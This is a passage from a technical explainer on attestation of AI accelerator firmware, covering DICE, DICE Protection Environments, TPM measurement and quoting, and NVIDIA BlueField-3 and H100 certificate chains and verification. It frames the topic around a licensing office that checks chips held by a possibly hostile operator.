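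A zero in the debug position of the flags normally means that debug mode is off, but if the mask excludes that position, the chip has not reported whether debug mode is on or off. A verifier that ignored the mask could therefore conclude without evidence that debugging was off. If the certificate has no mask, all the flags are meaningful.

The draft recommends marking DiceTcbInfo as "critical". X.509 rules require software to reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise a critical extension, so ordinary certificate-checking software is less likely to accept a DICE chain without a check of the measurements. Marking the extension critical does not help if the software recognises it but never compares its contents with reference values. A firmware version in the certificate's subject or issuer name is not a safe substitute, and the Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers not to take claims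 about a device's state from those fields.

### NVIDIA's BlueField-3 certificates

BlueField-3, a shipping data-centre network card with its own processors, uses layered certificates of this kind. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates, numbered L1 to L6. The firmware image includes L1 to L3. NVIDIA writes L4 into write-protected memory during production. The card's hardware root of trust and privileged boot code create L5 and L6 at every boot and keep them in volatile memory.

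L5 contains a SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable firmware. L6 contains a hash of the runtime firmware, and the private key for L6 signs the measurements that the card sends over SPDM. The card returns the whole certificate chain when a verifier requests it.

The two hashes help a verifier narrow down what changed. If only the hash in L6 is unfamiliar, somebody has replaced or updated the runtime firmware. If the hash in L5 is unfamiliar, the change could be in the first firmware or a hardware setting, because one hash covers both.

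Older products such as BlueField-3 can also cause trouble for verifiers. Each X.509 extension has a numerical identifier that software uses to determine how to read its contents. BlueField-3 follows an early draft from the Trusted Computing Group and puts an older format, TCG-DICE-FWID, under the identifier now reserved for DiceTcbInfo. Software that relied on the identifier alone would try to read the wrong fields. The older format, as Tao and colleagues implemented it, holds the device's public key and a firmware hash. It has no fields for a security version number or debug flags, so a verifier would have to get that information elsewhere.

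The Trusted Computing Group makes vendors responsible for telling verifiers how to recognise such certificates, for example by the vendor's name in the issuer field. It has also defined DiceTcbInfoAlias, an identical extension with a different identifier, for these vendors' newer products. A licensing office that checked many kinds of chips would need a list of these exceptions.

### Keeping secrets away from the firmware

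In the procedure so far, each layer's firmware handles its own secret directly. If a bug in accepted firmware leaks that secret, an attacker can compute the layer's keys and impersonate it. A DICE Protection Environment (DPE) reduces this risk by keeping the secrets and private keys isolated from the firmware. Firmware sends commands to the DPE and gets back temporary handles, much like those for Caliptra's key vault.

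The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment* (2024), a public-review draft, gives an example that translates to the accelerator as follows:

1. The boot ROM gives the DPE the UDS and the measurement of layer 0. It gets a handle and passes it to layer 0.
2. Layer 0 returns the handle with the measurement of layer 1. The DPE derives layer 1's secret and issues a new handle, which layer 0 passes on.
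3. Layer 1 does the same for layer 2 and tells the DPE not to allow any layers after that.
4. Layer 2 asks for the certificate chain, a certificate for its attestation key and a signature over the verifier's random number.

With the toy numbers, the values 47, 8 and 88 would exist only inside the DPE. Each handle works once and only in the session that created it, so layer 1 cannot use a handle that layer 0 has already used. The derivation and the verifier's checks can be the same as without a DPE.

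A DPE does not protect against every firmware flaw. An attacker who takes over layer 2 while it is running can use its current handle to request signatures, but cannot copy the key to another computer, so every signature request has to go through the chip. The DPE also relies on each layer to supply the measurement of the next, so a malicious layer 1 can supply a false measurement of layer 2.

The draft doesn't prescribe how strong the isolation must be. A DPE could be a separate security processor or part of an operating system's kernel, where an attacker who controls the operating system would defeat it. A verifier therefore needs to know where a chip's DPE runs as well as whether it has one.

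Implementations also differ in smaller ways. Trusted Firmware's *DICE Protection Environment*, the documentation for Arm's open-source version, described the service in 2023 as a work in progress. The service uses 32-bit handles, but only 16 of those bits are random, which allows 65,536 random values. The Trusted Computing Group's draft recommends at least 16 random bytes for a handle that refers to stored data. Arm's version partly compensates by tying each handle to the software component that owns it, so another component that guesses the handle still cannot use it.

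The Trusted Computing Group announced the DPE specification in *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance* (2025) and named Caliptra as a user. The group's later *DICE Protection Environment Command Response Buffer* (December 2025) defines a hardware interface for sending commands to a DPE. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in root-of-trust firmware with AI agents, explains that Caliptra's DPE derives identities for other components of the chip. An accelerator with Caliptra could use the DPE to give its main control firmware a DICE identity without letting that firmware handle the underlying secret.

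### What DICE⋆ proved

A DPE protects secrets from later firmware, but the code that first handles the UDS still has to be correct. A flaw there is unusually hard to fix. In Tao and colleagues' design, a fix to layer 0 would require new certificates for devices already in the field, and they warn that issuing these could mean a recall.

Their project, DICE⋆, used formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification for every permitted input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. The team, from the University of California, Davis and Microsoft Research, wrote DICE and layer 0 in a language designed for such proofs and then translated the result into C. The proofs established four main properties:

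- The code computes the CDI, keys and certificates exactly as specified.
- It has no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.
- It doesn't copy the UDS or other secrets into outputs where they don't belong.
- Its choice of instructions and memory addresses doesn't depend on secrets, so an attacker cannot infer them from timing or cache use.

Deriving the CDI was easier than creating the certificates. DICE took 533 lines in the proof language, including the proofs, and became 205 lines of C. Layer 0 took 24,241 lines, about two-thirds of them for creating certificates, and became 5,051 lines of C. The certificate code needed this much attention because a flaw in it could defeat the whole scheme. If two different measurements could produce the same certificate bytes, an attacker might load malicious firmware and get a certificate with the hash of accepted firmware. The team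 proved that its encoding cannot cause such a collision.

On a small microcontroller, the verified DICE and layer 0 ran in 897 milliseconds, compared with 1,099 for a handwritten version of about the same size. This shows that verification need not slow down the boot. It doesn't show that verified code is faster in general, because part of the difference came from a faster signature algorithm.

The proofs assume that the C compiler and the tools that check the proofs and translate the code are correct, and that the manufacturer issues certificates only to genuine devices. The team also had to trust 815 lines of C and 38 lines of assembly for the bootloader and hardware-specific tasks such as reading the UDS and erasing memory.

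One of those tasks is closing access to the UDS. The team proved that the verified code calls a function for this at the right point, but assumed that the function works. On the test chip the function is empty, because the hardware has no separate command for locking the UDS. The unverified bootloader therefore has to provide this protection, the most important in DICE, by leaving the chip's secure mode.

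The proof shows only that the code matches its specification, so someone still has to compare the specification with the standard. The paper gives the usual formula, with the UDS as the HMAC key, but the machine-checked specification uses a hash of the UDS instead. That change is harmless if the UDS is random and long enough, but the proof would also have succeeded if both the code and the specification had contained a harmful change.

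Tao and colleagues also excluded some attacks from the start, including deliberately causing faults in the chip and extracting secrets with an electron microscope. An operator that has the accelerator in its own building could attempt both.

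## Recording the boot in a Trusted Platform Module

DICE incorporates the record of the boot into the chip's keys. An older design keeps the record and the signing key in a separate security component, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is common in PCs and servers. The boot firmware measures each layer before starting it and sends the measurement to the module. The module stores the measurement and later signs a report, but it never examines the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) allows a computer to enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately.

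### Extending a register

The module records measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only ask the module to "extend" the register with new data:

`PCR = h(PCR || data)`

The module joins the register's current value to the new data, hashes the combination, and stores the result in the same register. During boot the data is usually a measurement, which is itself a hash. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* shows this for a widely used open-source PC firmware. The register stays the same size however many measurements go into it.

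Suppose the example accelerator had such a module on the chip. The toy function from the DICE calculation works here too, with the register in place of the secret and a starting value of 0:

| Step | Original firmware | Layer 1 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 0 |
| Boot ROM records layer 0 | 10 × 0 + 15 gives 15 | 10 × 0 + 15 gives 15 |
| Layer 0 records layer 1 | 10 × 15 + 23 gives 76 | 10 × 15 + 24 gives 77 |
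| Layer 1 records layer 2 | 10 × 76 + 8 gives 89 | 10 × 77 + 8 gives 2 |

The replacement layer 1 starts only after layer 0 has recorded the 24. It can send any value for layer 2, but to hide itself it would have to find one that takes the register from 77 to 89. As in the DICE example, 95 does this with the toy function, but a real hash function prevents the layer from finding such a value. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the first two were swapped, the register would end at 33.

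Every accelerator with the same firmware and settings ends at 89, because the calculation starts from 0 rather than a secret. A licensing office with 10,000 such chips therefore needs only one expected value. Under DICE, two chips with identical firmware had the final secrets 88 and 21, so the office needs certificates to connect each chip's changing keys to the measurements the chips share. A TPM's signing key also needs a certificate, but updating the accelerator's firmware doesn't change that key.

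### Twenty-four registers and a log

The Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) requires a PC's module to support at least 24 registers, numbered 0 to 23, and both SHA-256 and SHA-384. No software command can reset registers 0 to 15, which hold the record of an ordinary boot. Software can reset registers 16 (for debugging) and 23 (for applications), so a verifier shouldn't rely on those two for evidence about the boot. Registers 17 to 22 are for a "dynamic launch", in which the processor starts a new chain of trust without rebooting. They start with every bit set to 1, and only the launch hardware or, in some cases, software that runs after a launch can first set them to 0.

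The standards assign each register a subject. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, give this general scheme:

| Subject | Code | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Initial boot firmware | 0 | 1 |
| Drivers for add-in devices | 2 | 3 |
| Operating system loader | 4 | 5 |
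| Vendor's own measurements | 6 | 6 |
| Secure boot policy | none | 7 |
| Measurements that the loader makes | 8 | 9 |
| Measurements that the operating system makes | 10 | 10 |

With separate registers, an update to the loader changes register 4 but not register 0. A single register may still combine thousands of measurements, and its final value does not show which of them changed. The boot software therefore also keeps an event log, which lists each measurement with a description.

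The log can sit in ordinary memory, even though malicious firmware could edit it there, because the verifier can check it against the registers. The verifier doesn't always need the log. Early boot code runs in a fixed order, so there is normally one correct final register value for each firmware version. Linux can later measure thousands of files as programs start, in an order that varies between boots. The register that records those measurements has no fixed correct value, so the verifier has to go through the log.

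### The signed quote

A verifier requests specific registers and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The module hashes the register values and signs the result together with the nonce. This signed message, called a quote, also contains the version number of the module's own firmware and a count of the module's resets, so a verifier that polls regularly can detect a restart since the last check.

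The attestation key that signs the quote is restricted to prevent forgery. Without the restriction, malicious firmware could write a message that looked like a quote, put the value 89 in it and have the module sign it. The module therefore begins every genuine quote with a special marker. When software submits a message for hashing, the module checks whether the message begins with that marker and, if so, will not let the attestation key sign the hash.

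The verifier also needs evidence that the attestation key is in a real module. Each module can derive an endorsement key from its own secret seed, and the manufacturer can certify that key. In the Trusted Computing Group's usual procedure, a certificate authority encrypts a challenge with the module's public endorsement key and names the attestation key it is about to certify. The module returns the decrypted challenge only if it holds both keys.

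None of this establishes which computer the module is attached to. The computer's manufacturer can vouch for that in a separate "platform certificate", but Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a thief could move a module into a counterfeit device, and that a verifier might be unable to tell it from the original. They advise owners to protect the device physically, but a licensing office can't rely on that protection when it suspects the owner.

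### Replaying the log

With the quote and the log in hand, the verifier works through these checks:

1. It checks the signature on the quote and the certificate for the attestation key.
2. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the answer isn't too old.
3. It starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend formula to each log entry in turn, and compares the result with the quote.
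4. It compares the entries it cares about with its reference values.

On the example accelerator, the original log contains 15, 23 and 8. The verifier computes 15, 76 and 89, finds 89 in the quote, and recognises all three measurements.

If the operator has replaced layer 1 and the new firmware leaves the 24 in the log, the replay ends at 2 and agrees with the quote, but the verifier has no reference value of 24. If the firmware changes the 24 to 23, every entry matches a reference value, but the replay ends at 89 while the quote contains 2. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend distrusting the device in either case. They also let the verifier skip the log when the register has a known good value, so an office that expects 89 and finds it in the quote doesn't need to check the log.

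### Releasing a secret only to accepted firmware

A module can also enforce a condition locally, without a remote verifier. In a process called sealing, a program gives the module a secret and the register values required to release it. The module encrypts the secret so that only that module can decrypt it, and the encrypted copy can be stored on an ordinary disk. BitLocker on Windows and LUKS on Linux can use a TPM this way to unlock an encrypted drive during boot.

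On the example accelerator, the licensing office could seal each month's licence key to the register value 89. The replacement layer 1 would bring the register to 2, so the module would keep the key locked, even if the chip had no network connection. Layer 2 could also extend the register with a marker as soon as it had the key. A marker of 1 would move the register from 89 to 18, so later code couldn't unlock the key again. A verifier that asked for a quote after that would have to expect 18.

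Sealing has two drawbacks here. A legitimate update also changes the final value, so somebody has to seal the key again for the new firmware, or the chip will start without its licence. And once the module releases the key, it is in the firmware's memory, where a bug could expose it. It is safer to keep a signing key inside the module and have the module permit its use only while the registers have the chosen values. Changed firmware then can't use the key, much as it couldn't under DICE.

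### How the module compares with DICE

| | TPM | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Protected processor or execution mode, registers, permanent storage and a command interface | A secret with a read lock, and trusted code that can hash |
| Firmware update on the chip | New register value, same attestation key | New keys for the changed layer and every layer above it |
| Location of the signing key | Inside the module | With the firmware that uses it, or in a DICE Protection Environment |
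| Reach of a compromised layer 1 | Can request quotes and add measurements | Can copy its own secret and derive keys for the layers above |

Ozga, Sagmeister and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* that DICE was originally aimed at devices for which a TPM was too expensive or too large, such as small connected sensors. Those limits matter less for an accelerator that costs thousands of dollars. Speed is also unlikely to decide the choice between DICE and a TPM. The hardware TPM they tested took 9 milliseconds to extend a register and 209 milliseconds to produce a quote. That is slow for a cloud provider with many virtual machines, but harmless for a chip that records three layers at boot and reports once a month.

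The stable key makes a TPM easier to administer, since the office can record one public key per chip and keep it through every update. But the module signs whether the firmware is good or bad, so the signature alone carries no information about the firmware, and a verifier has to read the register values every time. With DICE, an office that has recorded a key from a known good boot can learn something about the firmware from the signature alone.

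The TPM has a clear advantage over plain DICE when accepted firmware turns out to have a bug. Its private key never leaves the module, so an attacker who exploits layer 1 cannot copy the key to another machine. A DICE Protection Environment gives DICE the same protection but needs some of the TPM's extra hardware. In both designs, the chip would keep reporting accepted firmware after the attack, because it took the measurements before the attacker exploited the bug.

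DICE, in turn, has an advantage when the attacker has the hardware. The register starts from a public value, and the measurements 15, 23 and 8 are not secret. If an attacker can reset the module without resetting the accelerator, the register goes back to 0 while the replacement firmware keeps running. That firmware can then send 15, 23 and 8, which brings the register to 89, and the module signs that value. DICE doesn't have this weakness, because a chip's chain of secrets starts from the UDS and no later firmware can restart it. This difference may well matter more than anything in the table for a chip in its operator's own building.

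### Discrete, firmware and integrated modules

How easily someone can reset a module separately depends on where it is. A discrete TPM is a separate chip that communicates with the processor over wires on the circuit board. Researchers have forced such modules to reset and then fed them false measurements, according to Lacko and Švenda's survey of earlier work. Others have eavesdropped on the wires, which could expose a sealed secret when the module releases it over an unencrypted connection.

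A firmware TPM is a program that runs on the main processor in a special mode, with memory that other software cannot read. It has no exposed wires, but it shares the processor with the code it reports on. Attackers have broken into firmware TPMs by disturbing the processor's power supply.

An integrated TPM, such as Microsoft's Pluton, is a block of circuitry inside the processor package. An attacker would have to take the package apart, which is delicate work, to reach the TPM's connection to the processor. Sources use the terms differently, and the Trusted Computing Group calls both of these last types "integrated", so a verifier would need to know more than the label. An accelerator that used a TPM to constrain its own operator would need the security block inside the package, and resetting the block would always have to restart the accelerator too.

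A TPM also has its own firmware, and for years users could only assume that it was the right version, as the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) acknowledges. The fix borrows the main idea of DICE. In a module with "firmware-limited" keys, the endorsement key changes whenever the module's firmware changes, and the module's small bootloader can certify the new key. The verifier then doesn't have to rely on the firmware to report its own version. The 2025 draft for PCs does not require this feature. For modules without it, the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware* describes another way to obtain the version number, but the firmware still supplies it.

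Modules have also had to be updated to resist attacks by quantum computers. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced support for ML-DSA attestation keys in March. The Quantum Insider's *TCG Defines Requirements for PQC-Ready Trusted Platform Modules* reports that the PC draft is now the group's baseline for calling a module ready for post-quantum cryptography.

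### A correct log can still be incomplete

A verifier can check that a log is correct by replaying it and comparing the result with the value in the quote. This check cannot show whether the log is complete, meaning that it covers everything that ran.

Suppose layer 1 on the example accelerator loads an extra module whose measurement is 40. If layer 1 extends the register with 40 but leaves it out of the log, the register ends at 57 but the log replays to 89, so the check fails even though nobody has tampered with anything. If layer 1 never measures the module, the register and the log both end at 89. The quote is genuine and all three entries match, so the verifier accepts a chip that is running unmeasured code.

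Lacko and Švenda built TPMSpy to find out how real systems behave. They ran each operating system in a virtual machine with a software TPM and placed a relay between the two. The relay copied every command the system sent to the TPM and required no change to the system. They could then compare this independent record with the system's own log.

They mainly studied systemd, the program that starts services on most major Linux distributions. They booted each version from 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, 1,000 times on the NixOS distribution. They also recorded boots of Ubuntu, Fedora and Windows 11.

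In the basic set-up, the relay's record agreed with the platform's log, but the documentation was less reliable. Systemd's boot loader began measuring the kernel's command line into register 8 in a 2016 release, but the manual didn't mention this until version 248 in 2021. In version 251 the loader switched to register 12. The operator of a verifier that expected a fixed value in register 8 would have had to work out unaided where the value came from and then why it had changed.

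The larger problems appeared when the researchers turned on systemd's later measurements, which need the kernel and its start-up files in one combined image. On Fedora 43, the relay recorded extensions to registers 11 and 15 that were missing from the platform's log. Systemd has listed such measurements in its own file since version 255, and before that it put them only in the general system journal. Linux lists its file measurements, which go into register 10, in another file. Some measurements that the researchers expected from the manual, including that of the command line in register 12, did not happen.

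A verifier that requests only the platform's log therefore cannot replay registers 10, 11 and 15 on such a machine. Either the verifier will reject an uncompromised computer or, perhaps more likely in practice, its administrator will stop checking those registers. Lacko and Švenda conclude that the inconsistencies prevent reliable attestation and disk decryption on the affected systems. That seems a little too strong for the scattered logs, since a verifier can be configured to request the other files. But if a measurement was never made, no other file can replace it, and a policy that depends on that measurement gives no protection.

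TPMSpy cannot find unmeasured code either, because a component that nobody measures sends nothing over the connection. Lacko and Švenda suggest analysing the source code, or checking that the system measures every piece of code it loads into memory. Outsiders can attempt this for Linux because its source code is open. For an accelerator with closed firmware, the vendor would have to do the review or give somebody else access. Even a verifier that has all the correct hashes must rely on that review for the claim that nothing else was running.

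### Why a server's module does not cover its accelerators

Most AI accelerators sit in servers that already have a TPM, but that TPM usually doesn't record the firmware that controls the accelerator. It receives measurements from firmware on the server's main processor, which can hash only what it can read. For an add-in card, this is usually the small driver that the card supplies for the main processor to run during boot, and its hash goes into register 2. The firmware that controls the accelerator runs on the accelerator's own processors, from its own memory.

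The server can request information about the accelerator's firmware over SPDM. TianoCore's *Checklist for Platform Developers* tells firmware authors to record the configuration of devices that support SPDM as separate events in the log. The server's module then holds a copy of the accelerator's response, as relayed by the server's firmware. If the accelerator has no trustworthy way to measure itself, a signature from the server's module doesn't make that response more trustworthy.

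A record made during the server's boot would miss the H100's last two firmware images, because the host driver that supplies them starts only after the server's own firmware has finished. Some other components have the same problem. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* notes that a server's management controller, a small computer that administrators use to control the machine remotely, may have its own TPM because it runs in isolation from the main processor. For devices without a full TPM, *Looking Forward* points to DICE.

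To determine what an accelerator is running, a verifier therefore needs a report signed by the accelerator itself. If it also uses the server's report, it must establish that both reports come from the same machine.

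## Collecting and checking the report of an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's H100 produces a signed report about its firmware as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's code and data from whoever operates the machine. A hospital might use this mode to run a model on patient records in a rented data centre. The hospital's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's main processor encrypts so that the host's administrators can't read it. Before sending any data to the GPU, software in the virtual machine requests and checks the GPU's report.

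The hospital, like the licensing office in the running example, has to assume that the server's operator may be hostile. NVIDIA's design accounts for an attacker who controls the host's operating system, rewrites the GPU's firmware storage or removes the card, but not for one who opens the chip's package. The hospital has no reason to falsify the result of the check, because it checks the report to protect its own data. The office itself needs to check the report, because an operator trying to escape a usage limit does have a reason to falsify the result.

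Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and the Ohio State University. NVIDIA publishes overviews and the source code of its kernel driver (the host software that controls the GPU), but much of the rest is closed. The team added logging to the driver, intercepted calls from closed libraries, and extracted reports and certificates on a server with eight H100s. They compared their observations with NVIDIA's talks, patents and papers. They could not observe the GPU's internal processors directly, so they inferred part of their account.

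### The H100's boot chain

Three small processors inside the H100 matter for attestation. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts as soon as the GPU has power, then checks the firmware that runs after it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises and manages the GPU. SEC2, also called the Secure Processor, protects traffic between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine. Some boards also have a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, as an external root of trust.

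The external chip (if there is one) boots first, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...* that Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer. The external chip controls the board's flash storage, so it checks the FSP's firmware first, and the FSP's own boot ROM then checks it again. Somebody who replaced the external chip would therefore still have to get past the boot ROM inside the GPU.

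The FSP has finished its own boot by the time the host loads the driver. The GSP then starts as follows:

1. The driver takes two images from its software package and puts them in ordinary, unprotected memory. One is the GSP's first mutable code (GSP-FMC), and the other is the resource manager (GSP-RM).
2. The driver sends the FSP the address of GSP-FMC, along with its hash, a public key and a signature.
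3. The FSP copies GSP-FMC and checks the signature.
4. GSP-FMC copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory and checks that too.
5. GSP-FMC starts GSP-RM.

In both cases the GPU makes its own copy. Otherwise, a hostile host could change an image in its own memory after the GPU had checked it.

*FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, adds that the message contains a SHA-384 hash and a 3,072-bit RSA key and signature. Because the driver supplies the public key, an attacker could try to sign a malicious image and send a matching key with it. The FSP presumably prevents this by comparing the key with a value in its ROM or fuses, but the Linux documentation doesn't mention that step. NVIDIA states in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that the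 hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

If that protection works, an operator cannot start home-made control firmware on an H100, so the report mainly shows which signed version is running.

The FSP also manages settings that NVIDIA calls "knobs", such as confidential-computing mode, memory error correction and the configuration of links between GPUs. Software can change these settings without changing the firmware. Each knob has a value for the current boot and a stored value for later boots. The H100's measurements cover some configuration as well as firmware, but the Linux documentation doesn't connect individual knobs to entries in the report.

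### An attestation key that depends on firmware

The H100's keys follow the DICE pattern. NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the fuses of each GPU during manufacture and certifies it. Gu and colleagues match this certificate to the GSP's boot ROM, which never changes, so a firmware update doesn't invalidate the certificate. Once GSP-FMC has loaded, the GPU combines a fused secret with firmware measurements to derive the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

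Gu and colleagues don't specify which measurements go into the attestation key. The sequence they describe suggests that the key depends on GSP-FMC but not on GSP-RM, which loads later. If so, a different GSP-FMC would change the attestation key, while a different GSP-RM would change only the report's measurements. A verifier should therefore not treat a familiar attestation key as proof that all the firmware is unchanged.

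It is also unclear which processor signs the report. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA assigned attestation to the FSP. NVIDIA's patents suggest that SEC2 signs it, and SEC2 is supposed to be the only engine that can read the device identity key. The forum reply describes a signing partition on the GSP, separate from the partition that handles messages.

Gu and colleagues, who compared only the FSP and SEC2, argue that the choice of processor makes no difference to security because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts all of NVIDIA's firmware, but the choice matters more to an outsider who wants to know what a firmware bug could expose. The GSP also runs the resource manager, which takes commands from the driver, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on that connection. If the attestation key is also on the GSP, the key's safety depends on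 how well the GSP separates its partitions.

Another gap is that the firewall in confidential-computing mode hides most, but not all, of the GPU's control registers from the host. The team read the whole 16-megabyte register space in four-byte steps and got zeros from 99.78% of it, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so the team could not tell whether any of these were dangerous and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

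| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Only firmware signed by NVIDIA runs | NVIDIA's white paper |
| The order is FSP, GSP, SEC2 | Forum reply attributed to an NVIDIA engineer |
| The FSP checks GSP-FMC, which checks GSP-RM | Driver code and Linux documentation |
| The chain has five certificates and the report has 64 records | Data that Gu and colleagues extracted |
| SEC2 alone can read the device identity key | Inference from patents |
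| Which processor signs the report | Conflicting accounts |
| How the GSP hands over to SEC2 | Unknown, because it happens inside the GPU |

### How SPDM carries certificates and measurements

The verifier gets its evidence through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), the standard that also appeared in certificate provisioning. DMTF, an industry standards body, maintains it. In SPDM, a requester sends commands and a responder answers them. On the H100, the driver is the requester and firmware on the GSP is the responder.

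The requester and responder first agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms. The requester can then ask for the certificate chain with one command and for measurements with another. The measurement request contains a nonce, and the responder signs its response together with that nonce. SPDM standardises the format of these messages but largely lets the vendor decide what each measurement covers. A verifier can therefore use the same commands for a GPU and a network card, but needs separate reference values to interpret the responses.

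SPDM can also set up an encrypted connection. The driver and the GPU use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which establishes a shared secret without sending it over the connection. On the H100 they derive 44 keys from that secret: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data. A customer needs this encryption because the data would otherwise cross the server unencrypted. The licensing office can read a report without it, because the operator can carry the signed report to the office and any change on the way would invalidate the signature.

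*Formal Analysis of SPDM*, by Cremers, Dax and Naska, presents the first formal models of the protocol's three modes, for version 1.2. A formal model describes a protocol precisely enough for software to check its security properties, usually against an attacker who can read, block and alter every message. Modeling SPDM is valuable because researchers can't simply reuse earlier proofs about TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. SPDM borrows from the design of TLS 1.3 but isn't identical to it.

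A model of the protocol doesn't cover the firmware that implements it. A GPU could follow SPDM correctly and still sign a false measurement if the code that took the measurement was faulty. Results for SPDM 1.2 also don't automatically apply to several of NVIDIA's network cards and switches, including BlueField-3, for which NVIDIA documents SPDM 1.1.

### The verifier's procedure

To check an H100, the verifier goes through these steps:

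1. It generates a random 32-byte nonce and requests a report that contains it.
2. It collects the five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the device identity key. The driver supplies three more, for NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and the root.
3. It discards the root certificate from the driver and uses its own copy.
4. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
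5. It checks the report's signature and nonce, and confirms that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.
6. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and fetches a reference manifest for each. The VBIOS is the firmware in the card's flash storage.
7. It checks each manifest's format, version, signature and certificates, again using its own copy of the root.
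8. It compares the 64 measurement records in the report with the values the manifests allow.

In the software that Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier checks the certificates before it requests the report. A different order would give the same result as long as every check succeeded.

Replacing the root in step 3 is essential because a hostile driver could create its own root, certify a key that is in no GPU, and send the verifier a complete chain in which every signature is valid. The verifier can detect this only by using a root that it obtained separately.

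The nonce has to come from the party that wants the assurance. If the operator chose it, the report could be days old and describe firmware that the operator had since replaced. An office with many GPUs doesn't need a separate nonce for each. In a sample result from Intel's attestation service (Intel, 2026), two GPUs in the same server have the same nonce but different device identifiers.

The verifier checks for revoked certificates with the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a server reports whether a certificate is still good. The verifier sends a nonce with this request too, so that nobody can replay a "good" response from before NVIDIA revoked the certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results a verifier can return, includes a warning for certificates that NVIDIA has put on hold.

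In step 6, the verifier chooses the manifests according to the versions in the report. A match means that the GPU is running the release it reports, which may not be the release an outsider wants. Suppose an operator installs an older VBIOS that NVIDIA signed and the GPU still accepts. The report contains the older version number, the verifier fetches the manifest for that version, and all the records match. The check fails only if NVIDIA has revoked the manifest's certificate or if the verifier has its own rule against that version.

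When every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state, which lets it run programs. This suits a customer who is protecting data, but it would not enforce a usage limit against an operator who controlled the virtual machine, because the operator would also control the switch. To enforce a limit, the licensing office would have to check the report itself and make something the operator needs, such as next month's allowance, depend on the result.

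### What a failed check can mean

Most failures have both innocent and hostile explanations. The innocent ones below come mainly from NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

| Failed check | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Software fault | The operator sent an old report |
| Certificate chain | Faulty driver or missing root file | NVIDIA never certified the key |
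| Revocation status | No connection to the OCSP service | The GPU uses a key that NVIDIA no longer trusts |
| Report signature | Corrupted data or a bug in the GPU's firmware | Somebody altered the report |
| Firmware identifier | Fault in the software that collected the evidence | The certificate comes from a boot with different firmware |
| Manifest lookup | Network failure or an unsupported version | The report contains a version that NVIDIA never released |
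| Manifest signature | Damaged file | Somebody forged the reference values |
| Measurements | Developer mode, unsupported version or hardware repair | Somebody changed the firmware or settings |

NVIDIA's confidential computing has a developer mode that keeps encryption on but makes performance counters available so that programmers can tune their code. Ordinary confidential mode turns the counters off because they could reveal something about the data on the GPU. A verifier is therefore right to reject a GPU in developer mode for sensitive work, even if the mismatch is innocent and the GPU is running the right firmware.

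Hardware repairs can also cause a mismatch. When some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) developed faulty memory channels, NVIDIA permanently disabled those channels by burning fuses. The GPUs still worked, but their measurements changed. NVIDIA warns that attestation may fail with drivers before version 550.127.05, which do not recognise the repair. A verifier that gets a mismatch from an older driver can ask the operator to update the driver, then repeat the check. The new check should succeed if the repair was the only cause.

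After a measurement mismatch, NVIDIA generally advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the mismatch remains, it tells them to stop using the device and report the problem to the machine's owner. This advice suits a cloud customer but doesn't help a licensing office, which suspects the owner. The office would need its own procedure to tell a repaired GPU from an altered one, probably including an inspection for cases that software cannot resolve.

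### The driver itself is outside the report

The name of the driver manifest is misleading. In another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports compiling and loading a modified kernel driver for an unrelated experiment. The developer expected the "driver" measurements to change, but the GPU still passed attestation.

According to the thread, these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. The signed report covers the VBIOS, the fuses and that firmware, all on the GPU's side. To check the driver, the verifier needs a measurement of the virtual machine that runs the driver, and that measurement must come from the main processor's own attestation.

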